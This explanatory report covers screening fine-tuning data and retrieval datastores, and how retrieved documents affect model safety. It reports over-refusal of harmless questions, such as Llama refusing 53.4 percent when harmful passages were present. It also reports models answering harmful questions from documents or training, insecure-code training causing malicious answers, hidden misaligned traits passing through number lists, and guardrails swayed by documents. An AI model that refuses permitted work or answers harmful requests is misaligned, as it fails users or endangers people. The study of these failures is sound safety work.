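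Comparing the filters at a 20 percent cut, however, puts the scoring model at a disadvantage. Its filter removed between 15.4 and 15.7 percent of each of seven groups of examples, covering mathematics, code, tables and science. Such similar rates would be expected if nearly all of these examples had the same score, because the program broke ties at random. Much of what this filter removed was therefore probably a random sample of harmless text. When Reddy and colleagues removed only 10 percent, the attack rate on the small Llama was 35.0 with the scoring model and 33.7 with gradients, a difference within the margin of error. Removing more made the scoring model's filter perform worse, while the gradient filter kept improving up to 20 percent.

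A filter that relies on surface features can find the small, visibly harmful part of a fine-tuning set, but it can't identify the other examples that the gradient filter removed, because they look innocuous. The gradient filter tended to remove failed attempts to run a program, simple requests for Python functions and arithmetic stories. It also removed some curt refusals while keeping longer, more helpful ones. Reddy and colleagues suspect that short, direct answers train a model to comply immediately, but they stress that they haven't shown that any of these features causes harm.

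In Mistral and Qwen models that had begun giving malicious answers after training on insecure code, the gradient method could partly connect those answers to the code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time in Mistral and 60.4 percent in Qwen. In the same models before that training, the figures were 43.1 and 55.2 percent, close to chance. For this kind of damage, the method is more useful for investigating afterwards than for warning in advance.

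Checking examples one at a time can also miss problems that appear only when the model applies what it learned in a different setting. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used only examples that were appropriate in their own setting. On questions about gender equality, where the same behaviour was inappropriate, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent, depending on the model.

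### Traits with no visible content

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from Cloud and colleagues (2025). A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything but numbers and separators. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

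Harmful traits can pass the same way. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study (2026), student models trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful output, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Filters for words, topics or tone cannot detect such traits in a list of numbers.

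Nief and colleagues think the channel is fragile. In the open models they tested, it appeared only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. Before training, one student named the wolf in 8.9 percent of answers. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when they were absent. However, LoRA is widely used, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public.

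### What to inspect first

Wang and colleagues advise developers to start with the correctness of the data used near the end of training, which in most projects means the answers in the last fine-tuning set. An answer such as "Don't mention suicide to the patient, or you may give him the idea" is courteous and would pass any filter for tone, but it contradicts the advice in the nurses' thread. Someone who knows the subject has to read the answers. At a minute each, 6,000 answers take 100 hours, which is feasible for a medical product. A set the size of Tulu 3 would take one person about eight working years, so a developer could use a content classifier and gradient scores to choose which answers to read.

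The developer should next check whether a person or a model wrote the answers. If it was a model, the developer needs to know which one, what instructions it had and whether it behaves well, because the text alone may not show this.

Swearing and contempt are the easiest problems to find, and the case for removing them is much stronger in answers than in prompts. A model for nurses will get messages from frightened and angry people, so its fine-tuning data should include examples of good replies to them. A filter that deletes the whole exchange because the user swore removes those examples.

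If fine-tuning has made a model misbehave, a small amount of good data may repair much of the damage. Wang and colleagues reduced the misbehaviour of their insecure-code model to 0.1 percent by training it on 120 examples of secure code, though some other unwanted behaviours didn't fully disappear. The recipe experiment is a reason to test the repaired model with prompts that resemble the bad training data as well as with general questions.

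## How is a retrieval datastore screened, and what should be kept out of it?

The operator of a datastore usually knows who will search it and why, whereas a pretraining team has to make one decision about each text for all future users. An operator can show a document to one department and hide it from another, so there is less reason to delete it. Deletion also does more harm, because a company's datastore may hold the only searchable record of what a manager shouted at a trainee.

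### Records in which the insult matters

Company datastores contain complaints, chat logs, personnel files and legal evidence. If an employee reports harassment, the investigator needs the exact words. If the retrieved chunk contains only "the manager used inappropriate language", the investigator can't tell whether the manager used a racial slur or swore at a printer.

Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied pretraining filters to real corporate email in *EnronQA*. They started with 517,401 messages from Enron, a collapsed American energy company, and used Dolma's two classifiers to keep only emails rated safe with at least 90 percent confidence. The sexual content filter removed 149 emails and the toxicity filter removed 412, together about half a percent of the emails that reached this step. The subject lines of the removed emails include "Re: Richard Sucks!!!!!!" and "I AM FEELING NEGLECTED".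 Removing such emails was reasonable for a public test set, but in a working company either one might be evidence in a grievance.

Their quality filter removed far more, 89,246 emails. Among other things, it required emails to have between 50 and 1,000 words, so it would discard a one-line message approving a payment.

Most of what a company needs to keep out of a general store is confidential rather than rude. FINOS's *Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists five categories:

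- personal details, such as names, addresses and employee numbers
- business secrets, such as merger plans and pricing
- internal operational data, such as passwords, security settings and audit findings
- customers' confidential data, such as transactions and loan applications
- legal and regulatory matters, such as privileged advice and investigations

None of these depends on tone, so a polite memo about an unannounced merger can do more damage than a furious email about a late delivery.

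FINOS advises including only data that the system needs for its purpose. By that test, passwords should stay out of every store, because no assistant needs to quote one. Investigation files have legitimate readers, so they belong in a separate store that only those readers can search. FINOS also warns against removing too much. If a filter deletes every mention of a company, a financial assistant can't analyse that company. A customer's name is sensitive beside an account balance but not in a news article, so a list of forbidden names would cause mistakes in both places.

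### Choosing sources and checking documents on entry

Leaving out a whole source or type of document takes the least work, since nobody has to process it. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a support assistant at a Romanian agency that distributes European Union money for rural development. Mușetoiu started with 21,346 resolved tickets from the agency's help desk and dropped password resets, other routine requests and tickets with empty resolutions, which left 15,073.

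A sensible rule can still miss the valuable part of a document. For example, technicians often wrote only "solved" in a ticket's resolution field and attached a note with the database script that fixed the problem. Including the notes raised the share of tickets with such scripts from about 0.7 to 9 percent.

IBM's *Curating and integrating unstructured data* describes a tool for this stage that analyses a collection, groups the documents by kind and lets the operator choose which groups to process. A companion IBM product has ready-made modules that filter documents and redact personal data, hate, abuse and profanity. The abuse and profanity module uses a language model with 24 billion parameters, over 600 times as many as the small detector that Jonker and Gomstyn recommend for speed. A company with a few hundred thousand documents can probably afford to run it.

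Entry to the datastore is also the best time to judge a document's tone, because the document is still whole. After Mușetoiu's system split the tickets into chunks, 73 percent of the tickets with a runnable script had the script and the description of the problem in different chunks. Splitting can also separate a quoted insult from the complaint about it.

Mușetoiu solved the problem by giving the model the full ticket whenever a search found one of its chunks. The answers then included 83 percent of the key technical names from the real solutions, up from 46 percent. But this method can bypass a filter that deletes single chunks, because the full ticket still contains the deleted text. An operator who uses this method has to screen the full documents too.

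A person can review doubtful documents. Mușetoiu's index has 24,914 chunks, so reviewing 1 percent of them at a minute each would take about four hours. For a company with 50 million chunks, reviewing 1 percent would take more than 8,000 hours.

### Deleting, masking or rewriting a chunk

After splitting the documents, the operator can score each chunk with a classifier and decide what to do with those above the threshold. Deleting them is simple and usually reversible, because the original remains in the mail or ticket system. The main drawback is that people who search the store get no sign that anything is missing.

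Masking hides a few words and keeps the rest of the text. Mușetoiu replaced user names, project codes and similar details with placeholders such as "user". The assistant then passed 23 of 27 checks, up from 20, because it wrote general templates instead of copying another applicant's details into a draft. The test was small, and an unrelated configuration error was affecting the system at the time.

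The program also masked two common Romanian words everywhere for eleven days because they had got onto the list of user names, which degraded about 3,000 chunks. Mușetoiu now treats any supposed user name that appears in more than 1,000 tickets as an ordinary word. The program also failed to mask a technician's full name, which nobody noticed until the assistant repeated it in reply to a test question.

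Secrets without a fixed format are harder to mask. In *RedacBench* (2026), a test of how well language models redact documents, the model that removed more sensitive information than any other kept only 37.6 percent of the harmless information.

An operator can also store the original and mask the finished answer. *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2026) compared the two approaches on Enron emails, news articles and court cases. The table shows the results for the emails when a program deleted personal details. The first two measures compare each summary with one made from the original email, and 1 means identical.

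| Measure | Deleted before storage | Deleted from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Personal details leaked, from 0 to 100 | 31 | 38 |

The difference in wording makes early masking look worse than it is. Late masking only deletes words from the original summary, so the wording is bound to match, whereas early masking makes the model write a new summary. The two are close in meaning. Early masking also leaked less here, but when the program replaced the details with invented ones, late masking leaked less (18 compared with 30). Either way, late masking leaves the original text in the store, where a mistake in the access rules could expose it.

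Rewriting can remove a hostile tone that runs through a whole passage, which masking can't do. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Reading with Intent*, trained a model to turn sarcastic passages into neutral ones. This raised answer accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the passages were factually correct, but made almost no difference when some contained false facts. As with pretraining data, rewriting takes extra computation and can lose facts.

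### An angry email about a real fault

Suppose a kettle manufacturer receives this email:

> Your fucking K2 kettle blows the fuse every time it boils. This is my third. Some idiot on your helpline told me to try another socket, so I did, and now the plug is scorched. Call me today or I'm coming down there.

The company's engineers use a RAG system to look for faults. The table shows three ways of treating the email before it enters the datastore.

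| Treatment | Text in the datastore | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity mask | The email, with "fucking" and "idiot" blanked out | Very little |
| Chunk deletion | None | The fault, the helpline's advice and the fire risk |
| Claim extraction | "A customer reports that a K2 kettle blows the fuse when it boils." "A customer reports that the plug scorched after the helpline suggested another socket." | The anger, the possible threat and the unclear remark "This is my third" |

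The mask has little downside and preserves the evidence, although the email still sounds hostile. A tool that hides whole offensive phrases would be riskier. Jonker and Gomstyn describe one that marks "horrible drivers" as the offensive part of "Those people are horrible drivers." In complaints, it might hide an allegation such as "dangerously careless" along with the insults.

Deleting chunks that contain swear words could distort the company's picture of its product. If 40 customers report scorched plugs and 15 of them swear, the engineers will see only 25 reports. Customers with scorched plugs may also be more likely to swear than customers with slow kettles, so the filter could remove reports of the most serious faults most often.

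A claim extractor uses a language model to turn a text into short factual statements that make sense by themselves. It keeps the fault and drops the tone, but it has to interpret the email first. "This is my third" could mean the third K2 to fail or just the third kettle the customer has owned. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, an extractor that produces a claim only when confidence in the correct reading is high. Claimify might therefore leave this sentence out, even though an engineer would want to know about a repeated failure. The claim also needs the words "a customer reports", because without them the datastore would present an unverified complaint as fact.

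Extractors can also add content that isn't in the source. Mușetoiu had a language model condense groups of similar tickets into 41 standard instructions, and 23 of those instructions contained destructive database commands that weren't in any of the tickets. In the replacement, a program copies the script word for word from a real ticket and the model writes only the explanation around it. The kettle company could likewise keep "the plug is scorched" as a direct quotation and link each claim to the original email.

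"I'm coming down there" may be a threat, or the customer may just plan to return the kettle in person. An engineer doesn't need the sentence, but someone responsible for staff safety should read it before an extractor removes it. I expect a mask would be enough for this email. Extraction makes more sense for long messages that mix useful facts with gossip and private matters.

*Appropriateness Filtering of Claims for Corporate RAG Knowledge Base Storage* (Berg, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a student prototype from a language-processing course at the University of Minnesota. The prototype adapts Claimify to split emails into claims, then uses a language model to score each claim for relevance, confidentiality, tone, toxicity, speculation and consistency. The students plan to drop clearly toxic claims but keep ambiguous ones, such as a fact stated sarcastically, with their scores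 attached so that a search can rank them lower.

The project offers no evidence that this works, because every results cell in its tables still reads "TBD". It is also short of suitable data. The students have about 1,700 labelled Enron emails, but each label describes a whole email, not the individual claims in it. They were considering inserting business facts into unprofessional emails to create test cases.

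### Restricting a chunk to certain users

Labels let an operator keep a sensitive document without showing it to everyone. In Microsoft's Azure AI Search, a feature still in preview in 2026 copies labels such as "Confidential" from documents into the search index. When someone searches, the service checks their rights and returns only documents they may read. If the operator splits documents into chunks, each chunk needs its own copy of the label, or the filter won't work correctly.

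*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce such restrictions. The system can check labels during the search, keep a separate collection for each group of users, or search everything and discard forbidden results afterwards. Discarding results is the easiest to build, but the work describes it as insufficient on its own for regulated data, because the store has already released the forbidden chunk and a single filtering failure would pass it to the model.

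It can also ruin the search. If a user may read a share *s* of the chunks, and permission has nothing to do with relevance, the chance that none of the top *k* results is permitted is

(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>

When a system filters by permission only after searching, a user who is allowed to read 2 percent of the store gets nothing from a ten-chunk search about 82 percent of the time. *Securing the Agent* (2026) found that this kind of filtering returned all the relevant permitted chunks in the top five when the store held 100 chunks, but only 0.2 percent of them when it held 50,000. Databases that check permissions during the search avoid this loss.

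Separate collections give the strongest protection but take up more space. As *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains, a system with one index per role must store a chunk once for every role that may read it. A staff handbook open to 30 roles would need 30 copies.

Where an organisation already has reliable permissions, copying them is probably better than having a model guess from context who should see what. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG systems, cites a test in which an AI filter based on users' roles had an F1 of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94. In another system, a filter for confidential material caught only about 74 percent of it when the user's question didn't name the project.

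### Checking search results and answers

Filters can also run after the search. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* includes "retrieval rails", which can reject a retrieved chunk or mask part of it before it reaches the model. This leaves the store unchanged, so the chunk can stay available for other purposes. However, the extra check on every search slows down the answer.

Amazon's guardrails check the user's question and the model's answer. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, they can block either one or mask sensitive details in the answer. A customer pays for both checks and the model's work even if the guardrail blocks the answer. AWS's *Include guardrails in your flow in Amazon Bedrock* adds that a step that searches a datastore can have a guardrail only if it also generates an answer, so a step that only returns passages needs some other protection.

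### One chunk in a clinic, a school and a moderation team

Suppose a chunk from the nurses' thread contains the post "Nobody wants you on a ward, you r-tard" and a reply from its target, "Maybe everyone would be better off without me." A clinic, a school and a team of forum moderators each have a copy of the chunk.

If a patient at the clinic wrote the reply, it may be a sign of suicidal thoughts. The clinic should keep it word for word, alert a clinician, and let only the care team retrieve it. Masking the slur would do little harm, but a filter that deleted chunks about suicide would hide the warning from the people who need it.

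The clinic also has to check the filters on its assistant's answers. Google Cloud's *Knowledge assist filters*, which covers a product that suggests answers during customer conversations, warns that default settings can be too restrictive for some industries and may block legitimate questions about sensitive health topics. The product's safety filters cover dangerous content, sexually explicit content, harassment and hate speech, each with four levels of strictness. By default, the dangerous content filter blocks only the most severe cases, but Google still suggests that a healthcare provider switch it off so that the assistant is more likely to answer a question such as "What are the warning signs of suicide?"

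That solution is crude because the same category covers anything illegal, regulated or dangerous. A clinic that switches the filter off to discuss suicide also loses protection against answers on those other subjects. The product's separate document filters can limit a search to, say, approved clinical leaflets, which would reduce the risk without blocking the question.

The school should keep the chunk out of any store that pupils search for homework help. But deleting it everywhere could destroy a record of bullying. A member of staff responsible for pupils' welfare should read it straight away, and the school should keep it in a store open only to such staff.

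The moderators need the slur exactly as the abuser spelled it, because dropping letters is a way to get past word lists. They can mask both users' names and label the post with the rule it broke, so that a search for similar cases also finds the earlier decision. They also need a procedure for getting help to the target, because filtering the datastore doesn't provide one.

### When the policy changes

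Restricting a type of document affects chunks already in the store. If only the labels change, the operator can update them without changing the text. If a new rule masks or rewrites text, the system also has to re-encode the changed chunks. Mușetoiu re-encoded about 1,000 chunks in each table, which took minutes.

An operator who keeps each chunk's scores, as Berg and colleagues plan to do, can later lower the toxicity threshold from, say, 0.9 to 0.7 and find the affected chunks without running the classifier again. Masked text needs a record too. The data-preparation company Unstructured lets operators mark personal details without changing them, mask them and record what was found, or mask them without a record. The last option leaves the smallest amount of sensitive information in the store, but an operator who later discovers a faulty rule can't tell from the store which words it hid.

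Changes can also take effect late or without notice. In Microsoft's system, a new label on a document reaches the search index only after the next successful update, which can run as often as every five minutes. If a company updates its index once a night, a document marked confidential in the morning may stay searchable all day. AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, and advises customers to keep testing them. A clinical answer that passed last month could therefore fail this month, even though nobody at the company changed a setting.

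Deleting a document doesn't automatically delete the summaries or claims extracted from it. If the kettle company had to erase the angry customer's email, it would also need to find both claims taken from it. IBM's document sets record each document's source, the changes made to it and the material derived from it, so an operator can trace these summaries and claims.

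## Does a clean datastore make the answers safer?

Screening a datastore removes one source of harmful answers. The model is another source, because it can produce them from what it learned in training or from harmless documents. Two studies have tried to separate these sources, and their findings differ on how much risk remains when the documents are harmless.

### Harmful answers from harmless documents

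In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They used a keyword search to retrieve the paragraphs from a store of about 20 million, and instructed the models to answer only from them. The questions covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. The guardrail model Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

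Most of the models became less safe when given documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and the number of categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16.

The team then checked whether the paragraphs had caused the unsafe answers. They counted a set of five as harmful if two language models both classified at least one paragraph in it as unsafe. Only 5.3 percent of the sets were harmful. Most of these were about malware, and an encyclopedia's account of a famous piece of malware can help someone write a new one. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from six of the models.

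| Model | No documents | Harmless set | Harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Harmful documents made an unsafe answer from Llama-3-8B about four times as likely, but they were rare. Its overall rate is

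0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 9.2%

The second term accounts for 81.8 percent of the unsafe answers. If a perfect filter had removed every harmful set, and the model had then behaved as it did with the harmless ones, the rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2 to 7.9 percent, still far above the 0.3 percent when the model had no documents. This calculation assumes that the questions that retrieved harmful paragraphs were otherwise like the rest, which may not be true of the malware questions.

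An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers based on harmless documents and found two patterns. In some answers, the model had repurposed the information. It turned a paragraph about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit, and an explanation of how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In others, the model had added material from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

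They suspect safety training is partly to blame. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions that arrive without documents. A request to summarise five paragraphs looks like a different task, so the model may respond helpfully, as it would to a reading exercise. Even one paragraph could noticeably change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse.

Gemma-7B's low rate of unsafe answers is a misleading exception, because a model that can't find information in a document will look safe on a test of harmful questions. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, Gemma-7B got only 42.5 percent right and refused 22.2 percent, often because it failed to find the answer.

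### Separating the answer from its topic

In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (September 2026), Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents each model received instead of retrieving them with a search. They had a Claude model write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could help to answer, and used 346 of them to test five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model got every question under four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing at least part of the answer, with articles on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, and with random harmless articles about subjects such as birds and gardens.

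The first measure is accuracy, the percentage of harmful questions the model answered correctly. Another Claude model compared each response with the expected answer, and its judgments matched those of human raters about 95 percent of the time.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
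| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model answered far more harmful questions correctly when it was given an article containing the answer. Removing that article cut Gemma's accuracy from 74.9 percent to 8.7 percent, which is the strongest evidence for screening the datastore. Removing the subject from a model's pretraining data would not have the same effect, because filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt.

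The second measure is whether the response was harmful. Three guardrail models judged each response, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted it as harmful if at least two flagged it. By this measure too, all five models did worst when the answer was present. With on-topic articles that lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi's rate was slightly higher than without documents, though still very low, and Qwen's was clearly higher.

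The rates of harmful responses were lower than the accuracy scores. Some correct answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the guardrail models did not flag these as harmful, perhaps wrongly. Others gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes only.

The guardrail models also disagreed with each other. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but neither had a kappa above 0.48 with ShieldGemma. For questions about financial crimes, ShieldGemma flagged 0.8 percent of responses and WildGuard flagged 23 percent. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so fraud largely falls outside its definition of harm. The pattern across conditions was similar whichever model judged the responses, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single rate.

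### Why the two studies disagree

An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most models less safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear effect only in Qwen. The effect in Qwen looks like the one An and colleagues described. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents. With articles about weapons, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer, then listed steps it had learned in training. With random articles, it wrote only that they didn't contain the answer.

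The questions probably explain part of the difference. Each question in RAG-Safety-Bench asks for something specific from one article, so a model that has to rely on other articles can truthfully reply that the information is missing. The benchmark also leaves out requests to write harmful content or give specialised advice, where a model can most easily reuse harmless material, as it did with the speech about climate change.

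The studies also define a harmless document differently. An and colleagues counted a set as harmless unless two models flagged a paragraph as unsafe, so some harmless sets may have contained part of an answer. If so, their 81.8 percent figure is too high. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if another model judged that its on-topic articles did not answer it.

The two studies also tested different models. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related, but later safety training may have covered questions that come with documents. An and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them the questions would have broken the providers' terms of use, so neither study shows how the largest current models behave.

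The studies also seem to disagree on whether a long prompt is enough to weaken a model's safety training. An and colleagues concluded that longer prompts make unsafe answers more likely, but they tested harmful questions only with paragraphs retrieved for those questions. In RAG-Safety-Bench, random articles gave the safest results, which suggests that length alone is not the cause. However, many of the refusals with random articles mentioned only missing information, and a model that refuses for that reason may answer once a better search finds the right article.

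### Does a rude passage make a rude answer?

There is very little evidence on whether the tone of a retrieved passage carries over to the answer. No study in this literature seems to have given a current chat model the same facts in polite and hostile versions and compared the tone of its answers.

The closest test, *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), is several years old. It studied RETRO, a model that looks up similar passages while it predicts text. Retrieval raised the toxicity of RETRO's output more for toxic prompts than for harmless ones, probably because the passages most similar to a toxic prompt tend to be toxic. The retrieved passages had a mean toxicity score of 0.177, and the model's own text scored 0.146. Searching only Wikipedia lowered the retrieved passages' score to 0.132. RETRO only continues a text, so this result may not apply to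 an assistant that developers have trained to be polite.

Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026) write in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* that RAG systems are likely to reproduce and even amplify bias and toxicity in their sources. Their experiments concern false facts and don't test this claim.

In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) used language models to rewrite Wikipedia passages in eleven tones, including anger, condescension and sarcasm. Their question-answering test used only the sarcastic versions and checked the answers for accuracy, not for sarcasm. Replacing every passage with a sarcastic but accurate version changed the accuracy of four models by between −2.0 and +0.6 percentage points. Adding sarcastic passages with false facts ahead of the correct ones cut accuracy by 2.5 to 5.9 points. The test did not include false passages in a neutral tone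 for comparison, so the sarcasm may not have contributed to the loss.

The team also told the models that the passages were emotional text from the internet, asked them to consider the writer's intent, and labelled each passage as sarcastic or not. In the test with false passages, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 41.4 to 48.2 percent, but lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 45.0 to 42.7 percent. The smaller model also improved on ordinary passages without sarcasm, so some of its gain was unrelated to tone.

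Other researchers have changed the tone of the user's question instead. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones, and accuracy was lower with the very rude prompts in 27 of 36 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect on any task. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) also found clear differences between models. These results suggest that hostile wording can affect how well a model works, but an insult from the user may affect it differently from one in a document.

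A direct test could use the email about the scorched kettle plug. One group of prompts would include the original email, and a second would include the same complaint in neutral words. Each prompt would ask what is wrong with the K2, and human raters would score the answers for contempt towards the customer or the helpline. The raters would record separately whether the model quoted an insult or adopted the tone, because an investigator may need the quotation. A third group of prompts could add an instruction to stay courteous whatever the documents contain. Until someone runs such a test, an operator can't assume that this instruction works or is needed.

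### Refusing a harmless question

A harmful passage can also make a model refuse a question it should answer. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) built test prompts that each combined a question with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. In one example, a user asks about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain, and one passage offers a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

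Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 percent of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 percent. Llama rarely refused when all the retrieved passages were harmless, but it refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased. It refused most often on chemistry, followed by medicine and law. A clinic's assistant could therefore refuse to answer a nurse's question about suicide because the search also found abuse from the nurses' thread.

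The 53.4 percent probably overstates how often models refuse because passages are harmful. The models were instructed to use only the passages. When most or all of the passages were harmful, they may not have contained the answer to the harmless question, and a model that said so was following its instructions. The study counted both direct and indirect refusals but, unlike Indira Saravanan and Fraser, had no separate category for missing information.

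Maskey and colleagues reduced the refusals by steering each model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over harmless questions the model had answered, subtracted the average over those it had wrongly refused, and added a multiple of the difference to its activations as it wrote. Llama's refusal rate fell to 4.3 percent and Qwen's to zero. These results are inflated because the settings were chosen partly on examples from the test set. Steering a model away from refusal could also make it answer harmful questions, but the main results cover only harmless ones.

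Steering requires access to the model's internal activations. Companies that rent a model usually don't have that access, but they can screen the passages instead. For a clinic or a school, fewer needless refusals may be a better reason to remove irrelevant abusive passages from a datastore than any effect on the tone of the answers.

### What a search brings up

A mostly clean datastore can still supply poor documents to the model, because a search doesn't pick documents at random. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (May 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues sorted 2,000 Wikipedia documents into three levels of quality. In one datastore, 60 percent of the documents were high-quality and 20 percent were low-quality. Yet the low-quality ones made up 66 to 73 percent of what the search returned, and the high-quality ones only 6 percent. A low-quality document was therefore more than 30 times as likely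 to come up as a high-quality one.

The researchers attribute this to simple, confident sentences having encodings closer to those of users' questions. The pattern held with two different encoders. However, they defined quality by BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, rather than by tone or human judgement, so the finding doesn't show that a search favours rude documents. They also tested the effect on answers with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, and the share of dangerous answers was not much higher when every document in the store was low-quality.

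The general point still matters for screening. If a share *s* of the chunks in a store is harmful, and a harmful chunk is *r* times as likely to be retrieved as a harmless one, the harmful share of what the model receives is

*rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose a filter leaves 1 percent of harmful chunks in the store. If *r* is 1, a search that returns five chunks has about a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one. If *r* is 10, the harmful share of the results is about 9 percent, and the chance rises to about 38 percent. An operator who checks the filter by sampling the store at random would miss this difference. Running typical questions and inspecting the retrieved chunks is a better check.

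In the same paper, filtering search results did not consistently make answers safer. Yu and colleagues inserted false reassurances into some documents, such as claims that a risky supplement dose has no side effects, and tried several filters on the search results. When they had altered 30 percent of the documents, 14.7 percent of answers were dangerous without a filter and 10.3 percent with a perfect filter, which had the correct labels. When they had altered 10 percent, the perfect filter seemed to raise the share of dangerous answers from 9.3 to 14.3 percent. These opposite results suggest that the test was too noisy to measure a benefit, partly because few answers were dangerous even without a filter.

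### Adding a check on the answer

Screening documents can keep ready-made harmful answers and quotable insults out of the prompt. It doesn't prevent what Qwen did with the articles about weapons, since none of them contained the answer. Only a safeguard that acts on the question, the model or the finished answer can stop that response.

The usual choice is a guardrail model, but retrieved documents can mislead it too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models on 6,795 harmful questions and about 54,000 answers. They checked whether each guardrail's verdict changed when they added harmless Wikipedia documents to the question. On average, the verdict changed for 10.9 percent of the questions and 8.4 percent of the answers. Of the changed verdicts on questions, 72 percent had been right before, as had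 64 percent of a sample of 150 changed verdicts on answers.

One document was enough to cause most of the changes. Asking the guardrail to reason for longer, or warning it about the added documents, helped only a little. The easiest precaution is to send the guardrail the user's question and the answer without the documents, but then it can't compare the answer with its source, for example to confirm that a slur is an exact quotation from a complaint.

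Filtering the store and checking answers with a guardrail work best on different failures. If a school's store contains a page that encourages self-harm, removing the page is more dependable than relying on a guardrail to catch every answer based on it. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when an article supplied the information. If the model instead draws on what it learned in pretraining, cleaning the store won't help, but even an imperfect guardrail can still catch some harmful answers.

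In a long conversation, documents from earlier searches may stay in the prompt even after an operator deletes them from the datastore. Yu and colleagues tested four-turn conversations in which up to 12 documents accumulated. In one version, they blocked altered documents from searches in the last two turns but left those already retrieved in the prompt. Compared with leaving the altered documents available throughout, this lowered the share of dangerous final recommendations in two models and raised it in the other two. Removing altered documents from the prompt itself lowered the share in all four. The program that judged these answers flagged nearly three times as many as human raters did, so only the comparisons mean much. Still, an operator who deletes a chunk from the store should also clear it from conversations in progress.

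When a bad answer does get through, the operator needs to find out which chunk contributed to it. Gerami and colleagues have the model answer the same question several times and measure *H*, how much the answers vary in meaning. The influence of document *i* is

*H*(all documents) − *H*(document *i* alone)

In a test with one false document planted among five, this method ranked the false document first in 86 percent of the cases where the model had given a wrong answer. Asking a model to identify the false document worked in 73 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and needed far fewer runs. Neither method has a published test on rude or biased passages.

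Testing a model without its documents doesn't reliably show how safe the whole system is. An and colleagues used a program to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions. Most of the strings stopped working once the system added retrieved documents, although the documents had made the same model less safe when users asked harmful questions directly. A clinic that wants to know how its assistant handles questions about suicide has to test it with the clinic's own leaflets and records in the datastore, and repeat the test when those documents change.
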